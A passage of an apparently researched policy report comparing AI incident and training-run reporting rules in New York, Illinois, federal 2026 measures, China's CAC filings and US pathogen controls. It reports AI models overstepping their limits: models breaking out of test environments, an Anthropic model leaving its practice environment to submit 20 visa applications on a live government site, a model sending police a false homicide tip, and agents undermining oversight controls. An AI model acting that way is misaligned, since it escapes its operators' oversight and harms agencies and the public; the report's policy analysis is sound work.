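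The act joins the two starting points with "or" and does not specify that the earlier one applies. Sunday is probably correct, because the reasonable-belief test would have little purpose if a company could gain extra time by holding a meeting.

The report contains the same few items as California's, and three days after learning of an accident, a company may not know much more than that. As in California, the company may amend its report later but does not have to.

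Like California, New York also gives developers 24 hours to warn the police or another suitable authority when a critical safety incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The 24 hours start when the developer discovers the danger, which may be after it discovers the incident. The warning need not go to DFS, so the developer must still send the office its 72-hour report. New York's rule, like California's, may not cover a loss of control until somebody has been hurt.

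All frontier developers owe these reports, including those below the revenue threshold, but the Attorney General can seek fines only from large ones.

### What DFS could add by regulation

Cal OES is limited to the reports listed in SB 53, whereas DFS may adopt regulations to implement the RAISE Act and may "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples are requirements to provide information after an incident, to provide plans and protocols for sharing information, and to send frontier AI frameworks to the office. DFS could therefore require a developer to follow its brief initial incident report with a fuller one.

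It is less certain whether DFS could require notice of a training run. The examples are not exhaustive, and the act covers catastrophic risks that arise while a company is developing a model. The legislature also wrote in its findings that mandatory disclosures are necessary to give the government "timely and accurate information".

A developer challenging such a rule could argue that none of the examples resembles advance notice of training, and that lawmakers based the final text on a California law without such a duty. The argument that DFS may only "consider" new requirements looks weaker, because there would be little point in considering requirements that the office could never adopt. I think a short notice at the start of a run would probably fall within the power, but a demand for detailed technical plans would be harder to defend.

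DFS might also be able to use the disclosure statement to learn about training runs. The act requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office" and requires a new filing after any material change. If DFS asked companies to list the frontier models they were training, starting another run would arguably be a material change, and the company would have to report it, though perhaps not before the run began. Developers could object that the items listed in the act concern the company and its owners, not its research.

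DFS has so far concentrated on setting up the office. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the office had just hired its first full-time employee. The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). Large developers have until 1 January to register. *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among these developers. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit that was still hiring.

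Coverage of these steps mentions no proposed or adopted regulation that would require notice of training.

According to Spangler, Hochul has suggested that the state could go beyond reporting and require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The state would probably need a new law to mandate a kill switch, because the additional requirements mentioned in the RAISE Act's rulemaking clause concern reporting and publication.

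### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini, most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the RAISE Act, and the requirements for safety frameworks and audits take effect a year later. Reports go mainly to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and incident reports also go to the Attorney General.

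Illinois's law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's and New York's, but its definition of a frontier developer omits the phrase "intends to use." California and New York include a company that has begun training and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. Illinois covers a person who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model "using computing power" above the threshold. A newcomer that starts a run on 1 May and crosses the threshold on 30 May becomes a frontier developer in California on 1 May, but could argue that it does not become one in Illinois until 30 May.

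| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Quarterly, or a schedule the developer chooses | Quarterly, or a schedule DFS accepts | Quarterly, or another schedule, apparently with the agency's agreement |
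| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Specific protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notice of a training run | None | None | None |

Illinois's disclosure statement is almost the same as New York's, with the same ownership rules, a shared fee and a public list of companies. Because developers must renew it annually, its contact and ownership details should be more current, but like New York's, it does not have to mention training. The Illinois agency may also prescribe the form and require further information, so it could try to add a question about current training runs. The Illinois act does not include New York's separate power to consider additional reporting duties.

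Illinois avoids the uncertainty about New York's 72-hour deadline because its own deadline doesn't depend on the developer's determination. In the hospital example, the report would be due on Sunday regardless of what the safety committee was doing. Illinois also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold.

The annual audit is the largest departure from the other two laws. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York had passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy influence from industry. It also reports that Illinois faced fierce lobbying from technology companies, though not from Anthropic or OpenAI.

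The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Auditors check whether the developer has met its duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. They can see unredacted versions of the published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. An auditor might discover that a developer had assessed the risks of an unreleased model but left it out of its summary to the state.

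Officials would learn of this late, and perhaps incompletely. The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a redacted copy and send it to the agency and the Attorney General. Officials may ask for access to the report, but the act still lets the developer redact it. The act also doesn't require the auditor to list training runs or check the compute used in each one.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing specific safety methods into law, but a weaker one against requiring a short notice of a run's date and expected size, because that requirement would not prescribe how a company trains its model.

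All three states may accept some federal standards in place of their own incident-reporting rules. New York would still require developers to send DFS a copy of each federal report at the same time they file it. Illinois does not require copies, but it will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits.

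## The federal demand for incident reports in 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal reporting standards existed for the three states to accept, although the Trump administration had begun work on some. The administration had revoked the 2023 order and then asked developers to let officials examine new models before release. After several models broke out of their test environments over the summer, it also demanded accident reports. Officials called these reports mandatory but did not name a law that required them.

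| Date in 2026 | Measure | What companies are to share | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order | Access to new models for 30 days; information about software flaws | Voluntary |
| 29 September | Executive order and industry accord | No known duty to report training runs | Accord "morally binding", according to Trump |
| 9 October | Statement by a White House task force | Incidents involving their models | Described as mandatory |
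| 16 October | Guidance from three federal agencies | Incidents and near-misses during training and evaluation | Voluntary |
| 7 December | White House memo to agencies | Cyber threats and incidents | Voluntary |

### A voluntary review before release

President Trump signed the June order two weeks after postponing it over concerns that it might stifle innovation. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), the order asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for a 30-day review but did not require safety tests. It also called for a clearinghouse for AI companies and agencies such as the Treasury and the Pentagon to exchange information about vulnerabilities. In July the administration announced a related group for AI developers and providers of essential services, as Claims Journal's *US Launching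 AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported.

Officials could learn more about a model's abilities from the review than from the BIS survey, which relied on the companies' own test results. But for the developer that starts training on 1 May, finishes at the end of July and releases its model in mid-September, a 30-day review would not begin until mid-August, three and a half months after the start of the run. The developer could also decline to take part.

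One of the testers is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that cuts to agencies and the influence of outside interests undermined trust in the government's ability to oversee AI.

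### The private framework and the September accord

By August, break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had become a more urgent problem for officials than software flaws. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SiliconANGLE (2026) described a White House meeting on safety with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the talks were private and that lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

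*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) reported, citing sources, that the resulting framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by advanced models before their release, the kind of accident that had occurred that summer. The White House planned to keep the text secret, and the company representatives involved were essentially working from memory. This would make it hard for companies to check their own compliance and impossible for outsiders to check it.

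On 29 September the White House presented another executive order and an accord that company heads had signed. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, wrote that six frontier developers took part and that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, might let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

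The accord endorsed independent audits and precautions against cyber, biological and chemical threats, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software vendor's site. None of the reported commitments includes telling the government about a planned training run, although an auditor might look at how a company trains its models.

### Twenty visa applications

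In early October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force he said was meant to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Clayton chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

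Within days they had their first case. Anthropic had asked a model during a test to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there.

An Anthropic model submitted applications to the State Department through a form open to anyone, and Anthropic told the department about this on Thursday 8 October. A department official said that the department had processed none of the applications and that the model had not hacked or compromised its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

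| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic discovered it | When Anthropic told the agency affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visa application | May | Late September | 8 October |
| Nineteen more applications | August | Late September | 8 October |
| False homicide tip | July | Late September | Early October |

Philadelphia police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the incidents. The company took at least about four months to discover the first visa application, and it reported the applications one to three weeks after discovering them. A deadline that starts at discovery, as California's does, would have shortened only the time between discovery and reporting. To discover incidents sooner, a developer has to monitor its models and check their logs.

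California's law probably would not have required a report. Nobody was hurt, and accounts of the episode do not suggest that the model deceived Anthropic to evade its controls.

### What "mandatory" meant

On 9 October Anthropic briefed the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders responded the same day with a statement to the whole industry. They wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this "notification and remediation process is not optional". They called it "a critical national security obligation". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the statement as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

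The full statement, which Curi and colleagues published, cites no statute, regulation or executive order. It mentions only one document, "a memorandum of understanding with America's frontier SI labs", which is apparently the September accord. That is a weak basis for a legal duty, since Trump himself had called the accord "morally binding". The task force also addressed its demand to all AI companies, though a company that never signed the accord can hardly owe anything under it.

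The statement also left out most of what a company would need to know in order to comply:

- Incident: the statement does not define the term, so it could cover anything from a cyberattack to a wrong answer.
- Deadline: "immediately" could run from the event, from its discovery or from the end of an internal investigation.
- Recipient: the statement does not name an office or a channel for reports.
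- Contents: companies must disclose incidents, but the statement does not list what a report should contain.
- Penalty: the task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate delay, without specifying any consequence.

The 2023 order had a firmer legal basis, the Defense Production Act. The task force could have asked the Commerce Department to send developers another survey under that Act, but the statement does not mention it.

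The task force also did not start making rules to fill the gaps. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and relayed by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

Although the October statement looks like a request in law, companies still had practical reasons to comply. The federal government buys their products, and the Pentagon had already threatened Anthropic in February. The head of the consumer protection agency also helps lead the task force, so a developer that hid an incident would risk angering several powerful officials. But this pressure depends on who holds office and how much a company needs their goodwill, and it would have little effect on a developer with no federal business.

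### Emil Michael's reporting system

At the 15 October meeting, the task force assigned Michael to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, took charge of a working group on the accord. The task force also decided to commission a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

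Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter at that meeting. This started a 120-day period, ending on about 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. By 8 December, 54 days had passed.

At the next reported meeting, on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for incident reports, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. The story also reports that AI companies had often disclosed break-outs weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, which is a good reason to have a standard. Coverage up to 8 December mentions no finished standard.

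Michael's standards could also affect the states. If California accepted them in place of its own incident rules, developers could choose to report to the federal government instead of the state.

### Guidance on accidents during training

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the federal document that comes closest to addressing training runs. It sets out voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, for example by using websites or running code.

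According to Hoefer, the guidance's central definition is of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the measures its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control incident is caused by the AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or information. The visa applications seem to fit the definition, because the model left its practice environment and used a live government website without being told to.

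The guidance does not treat it as a control incident when an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions. Michael's system is broader in this respect because it is meant to cover jailbreaks and hacks too.

Companies can also report near-misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. For example, an agent in training might find a way out of its test environment, but an engineer closes the gap before the agent uses it. California and New York would not require a report because nobody outside the company was harmed, but under the guidance the developer could share the episode with NIST, the NSA or CISA. Collected reports could show which safeguards fail repeatedly and which ones catch the failures.

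The guidance also asks developers to respond internally by preserving evidence, keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what the agents did and finding the root cause. They should then write an incident report and strengthen their controls before the systems resume operation. This relates to the conditions for stopping a run, one of the eight things an official would want to know about a planned run.

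Still, officials receive an incident report only after something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. A company could train the world's largest model without an incident and have nothing to report under this guidance, so officials would not learn the run's size, its dates or the location of its chips.

### Protection for companies that report

A frank incident report can show what a company knew, when it knew it and which safeguards failed. Hoefer points out that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer trying to prevent the next accident. A developer therefore has a reason to write vaguely or wait for its lawyers.

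The administration considered a version of this problem at the 12 November meeting. The Express Tribune reported that the task force had discussed how to encourage providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Emergent wrote that officials had urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months for AI companies that report incidents, but the Reuters story does not support the claim that AI companies would benefit. Emergent also dated the meeting two days too late.

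The White House clarified the policy in a memo of 7 December, telling agencies to review their rules immediately and to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies have 12 months to encourage reporting and propose ways to reduce the liability it can bring (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*). This period does not give companies a year of immunity, and they would still have to fix the flaws they report.

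The memo is meant to extend the protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share cyber threat information with the government through set procedures. That law was due to expire on 11 December, according to *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026).

AI developers may get less from the memo than Emergent's headline suggested. The policy concerns cyber threats, so it might not cover a report about the visa applications, which involved no hacked computer. Agencies can limit their own enforcement, but they generally cannot stop a private plaintiff or a state attorney general from suing.

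The memo is also in tension with the October demand because it encourages *voluntary* reports, including reports of incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose. If the task force's statement had created a real duty, a developer's incident report might not count as voluntary, and the company could lose the protection by complying. Agencies will have to settle this when they write their policies, and Michael's standards could help by specifying which reports are compulsory.

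## China's algorithm and generative AI filings

China's two AI filings apply to services, not to training runs. A company must file if it offers the public a service that can influence opinion, regardless of how much computation it used to train the model. The first filing dates from 2022 and covers algorithms that recommend, rank or generate content. The second developed from the 2023 rules on generative AI, and in practice a company must complete it before launching the service. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs both with its provincial offices.

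### The algorithm filing

The first filing comes from a regulation on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. Its scope includes news feeds, search rankings and software that assigns orders to delivery drivers. According to DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), the regulation also covers algorithms that generate or synthesise content, although it predates ChatGPT.

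Only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" have to file. The regulation defines neither phrase, but they roughly describe a service that can shape what many people think or prompt them to act together. The provider has 10 working days from launch to submit its information, 10 working days to report any later change, and 20 working days to cancel the filing after closing the service. Officials have 30 working days to accept a complete filing, or to reject an incomplete one and explain why. If they accept the filing, the provider receives a number that it must display on its website or in its app.

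The filing is formally a notification, because the service is already running when officials receive it and the article on filing gives them no grounds for refusing a complete one. A separate article lets them assess the algorithm and set a deadline for correcting any problems.

The public sees only a small part of each filing. The CAC released the first 30 in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, and each usually consisted of one page with six short answers. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found almost no meaningful detail in them. The social network Weibo, for example, explained that its list of popular searches adds up three kinds of popularity and multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". An outsider could nearly have guessed that. Screenshots in the filing system's user manual showed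 that companies had to give the regulator considerably more:

| Information | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's basic principles, operation, uses and purpose | Regulator and public |
| Name and source of every open-source or self-built training dataset | Regulator only |
| Whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information | Regulator only |
| Security self-assessment | Regulator only |

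The manual does not show what the self-assessment must contain. Sheehan and Du concluded that the filing apparently did not give the government direct access to algorithms or their code, although some observers had believed it did.

In January 2023, a regulation on "deep synthesis" (AI-made text, voices, images and video) extended the filing duty to companies that supply the technology behind a service, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). One model can therefore need two filings. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once for its own app and website and once for its products for business customers, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a Bit Wise article based partly on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers.

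### The second filing, for generative AI

In July 2023 the CAC and six other departments issued interim measures on generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August. An earlier draft would have required providers to apply for a security assessment before offering any service to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final Article 17 limits this duty to services that can influence opinion or mobilise people, and requires their providers to file under the 2022 procedure. Read literally, this rule would let a company launch a chatbot and file it ten working days later.

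In practice, officials ran two parallel systems, according to lawyers interviewed by Bit Wise. The ordinary algorithm filing had become largely a formality, but public chatbots and image generators also had to go through a new "large model" filing, in which officials tested the model before launch, sometimes over several rounds. This procedure was poorly formalised and kept changing. One lawyer said that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later".

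The interim measures do not cover research and development, or business software that does not directly serve the public in mainland China. The boundary is uncertain, however. According to anecdotes from industry, officials sometimes asked for filings on products meant only for businesses.

If an app only calls a model that someone else has already filed, its provider registers the app with the local CAC office and does not have to submit a security assessment.

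### What a generative AI applicant submits

The Guangzhou city government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, lists the documents for both filings. The algorithm filing needs four: a signed undertaking, a statement of how the company manages algorithm security, the self-assessment and the text for publication. The generative AI filing needs many more:

- Description: the company, the service and its functions, how the algorithm works, the training data and the system for moderating content.
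- Security assessment: the company's report on its own tests.
- User documents: the service agreement and privacy policy.
- Annotation rules: the instructions for people who label training data.
- Keywords and questions: the list of terms the service blocks and the questions the company used to test the model.
- Access: details of the programming interface and two kinds of test account, one with the company's extra content filters and one without.

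Applicants assess themselves against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Under its predecessor, a February 2024 technical document, companies were to submit their assessment report when they filed, according to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the new standard, including the pass marks they must meet themselves.

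The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The pass marks below come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

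| What the assessor checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample of no fixed size | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
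| Answers to risky questions | At least 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering. That is probably why officials ask for an unfiltered test account. Without one, they could not tell a well-trained model from a badly trained one with a good filter.

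The company writes the test questions itself. It needs at least 2,000 risky questions, plus at least 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and must update them every month. It also needs at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of the eight "core values" risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These category minimums add up to 2,500, so the company decides how to distribute the other 7,500.

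The limit on refusals makes the political part of the test harder, because a company can't pass by training its chatbot to refuse every question about politics. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model has to give acceptable answers on these subjects.

The standard also covers how a company obtains and labels its data. The company must keep records of the data it collected, hold contracts for the data it bought and normally have people's consent to use their personal information. It must combine any foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data. Different people must label and review data, and a reviewer must check every item used to make the model safer.

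The Chinese filing is strongest on data and tests, two of the eight things an official would want to know about a planned training run, and gives far more detail on both than the EU's notification. But Guangzhou's list does not mention training compute, chips, the dates of the run or the results that would have made the company stop. On security, the standard requires regular checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and requires that training machines be kept separate from those that serve users. It does not specifically address theft of the model weights.

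### From the provincial office to the national one

The Guangzhou guide describes the route a filing takes:

1. The company contacts the provincial CAC office and obtains the form.
2. It prepares the documents, runs its own assessment and sets up the test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company changes the documents or the model and submits them again.
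4. The national CAC reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical assessment.
5. If the service passes, the company receives a filing number. If it fails, the company has to start the filing again.

Testing practices may vary by province. Some of Bit Wise's sources reported that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others thought the offices only forwarded the documents. Some lawyers believed that the CAC had outsourced testing to other institutions.

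The guide sets no deadline for either review. In February 2026 Beijing officials said a filing took two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). At that pace, a company that finished training on 30 July and applied immediately could launch at the end of September. Beijing has since opened four "service stations" that check draft applications to save time, and it plans to let the stations register apps on a trial basis, according to officials in Qianlong's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底"* (2026).

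This process works as an approval because a company cannot properly launch without a number, and it gets no number if the CAC doesn't respond. Officials can withhold the number until the company changes the model to their satisfaction.

Scholars have disagreed about whether registration amounts to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices, and Matt Sheehan, who wrote that officials treated registration "more like a licensing regime". The interviews support Sheehan's description for public chatbots, while Zhang's better fits the lighter registration of apps.

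The CAC publishes only successful filings, so it is hard to know how often officials block a service. One lawyer thought a company could not really fail, since it could always adjust its model and try again, though some might have to keep trying for a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45% had completed the filing. The rest were not necessarily waiting for approval, since academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

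Software distributors can add to the pressure on developers. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the interim measures took effect, a leading app store announced it was removing nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services. It told their developers that they lacked the permits to operate in China, according to Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023).

### The registry's growth and recent changes

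By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, and local offices had registered 955 apps or functions built on filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures below come from Bit Wise, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The end-of-2024 figures are the 2025 totals minus that year's additions.

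| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | No figure |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. About a quarter of the total came from Beijing, which had 325 by late October according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

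The CAC has to process hundreds of filings a year, most of them almost certainly for models far below the European and American compute thresholds. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting the full procedure to high-risk models. The 2026 announcements still describe the division between national filing and local registration.

The registry has also expanded to AI services that run on users' devices. In July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven such services on phones, and three more followed in September and October. Xiaomi and Samsung are among the companies that have filed phone services. In November, Apple completed a filing that extended Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). A company cannot monitor a model on a user's device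 as closely as one on its own servers, so the 2025 standard requires a keyword library and safety logs on the device, with regular updates whenever the device is online.

Separate rules for services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, and the CAC's latest total includes one newly filed service of this kind. Apps already on the market must display the name and number of the filed model they use. *人工智能月刊* (2026), from the law firm Merits & Tree, also records that officials dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a national campaign, and that China's planning agency wants to speed up work on a general AI law.

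### Training runs and catastrophic risks

A company could train a model with 10^26 FLOP and let its engineers use it for a year without having to make either filing, while a start-up with a small public chatbot has to file. Bit Wise also suggested that companies might launch products abroad while waiting for a result in China. Foreign users could then get a new model before Chinese officials finish testing it.

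The filing standard barely covers catastrophic risks. Its list of 31 risks does not mention biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. An assessor could treat instructions for making a weapon as promoting terrorism, endangering national security or breaking another law, but nothing requires the company to test for such instructions specifically.

The scoring would suit such risks poorly anyway. Suppose a company treated weapons instructions as one of the "core values" risks and wrote the minimum of 50 test questions about it. A model that gave dangerous answers to all 50 would lose only 2.5 percentage points on the bank of 2,000 questions and could still score above 90%. The refusal test requires at least 20 such questions out of 500, or 4%, so the model could answer all of them and still refuse 95% of the total. An average score makes much more sense for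 offensive language, where one bad answer does limited harm, than for weapons instructions, where one answer could help somebody kill thousands of people.

The pass marks also apply to the content a model produces, not to actions it takes as an agent. If a model broke out of a test environment without producing banned text or images, its score would not change. The 2022 regulation requires a kind of incident report, but it also concerns content. A provider that discovers illegal information must stop spreading it, keep records and inform the CAC.

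Even so, officials already have much of what they would need to test for dangerous abilities, including access before launch, unfiltered accounts and the practical power to delay a release. Bit Wise suggests a licensing system could become a stronger tool for governing frontier model risks. The CAC could start by adding questions about weapons and cyberattacks and setting a separate pass mark for them.

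### Censorship and technical knowledge

Many foreign observers see the filings mainly as censorship. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) concludes that the standards reflect leaders' fear of AI output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. All the insiders Bit Wise interviewed expected content control to be central to the official tests, and the keyword rules set a minimum twice as high for the "core values" risks as for the discrimination risks. But 23 of the 31 risks fall outside the "core values" group, and the rules on consent, copyright and labelling would serve a purpose even in a country without political censorship. CSET questions how closely companies will follow any of these rules while they rush to release new models.

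Sheehan and Du saw the first registry as a way for officials to learn about a technology they did not understand. They recounted a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to explain their algorithms to the CAC with metaphors and simplified language. Officials could use even a basic registry to find out what information they lacked and as a basis for demanding more. Sheehan and Du compared the registry to China's early attempts to control the internet, which looked clumsy until the government had learned enough to tighten them.

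The generative AI filing largely supports that prediction. Within two years, officials went from collecting dataset names and self-assessments to testing models themselves. Bullock hoped that the American reports would give officials similar experience, but BIS never progressed past its pilot survey.

The two readings are compatible because censorship determines much of what Chinese officials learn. They can study how companies filter training data and how hundreds of models answer sensitive questions, but they learn much less from the filings about how companies plan large training runs or whether a model could carry out a cyberattack. If the CAC has outsourced the tests, some of the expertise belongs to its contractors.

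## Registration and release reports for dangerous pathogens in the United States

American laboratories have had to report to the government on dangerous pathogens since the 1990s. The Federal Select Agent Program has run the current system since 2003. It covers "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. They include the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, and the toxin ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) jointly run the program.

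The program combines licensing with notification. A laboratory needs approval before it can have a select agent, and it must report accidents. California, New York and the EU also require AI developers to report accidents, but none of them requires approval for a training run.

### From shipments to stocks

A 1996 antiterrorism law first directed the health department to regulate transfers of select agents. Laboratories that wanted to send or receive one had to register with the CDC and document each shipment. Officials could therefore track new shipments, but a laboratory that had kept anthrax in a freezer for years and never shipped it did not have to file anything.

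That gap mattered in autumn 2001, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores and killed five people. Investigators had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacterium. In 2002, Congress passed a law that required registration to possess or use a select agent, as well as to transfer one. CDC and APHIS issued interim rules that December, and APHIS responded to public comments in *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (Federal Register, 2005). Officials could now learn who held each agent, where, and for what purpose.

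When the government adds an agent to the list, it can ask for a simple notice before it enforces the full rules. In October 2012 it added three viruses, including the one that causes SARS. It gave anyone who had them 60 days to notify CDC, and it gave laboratories new to the program another four months to comply with everything else.

### What counts as a select agent

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* lists each agent that the CDC regulates. The rules also cover genetically modified versions of these agents and genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus.

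For toxins, the rules generally apply only above a set quantity, rather like a compute threshold. One researcher may control up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering, but only 1 milligram of botulinum toxin, which is far more poisonous.

A laboratory can ask officials to exclude a weakened strain from the rules, much as an AI developer in the EU can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. If somebody later restores the strain's virulence, the rules apply again. APHIS received one such request in 2024, for a strain of African swine fever virus, and refused it.

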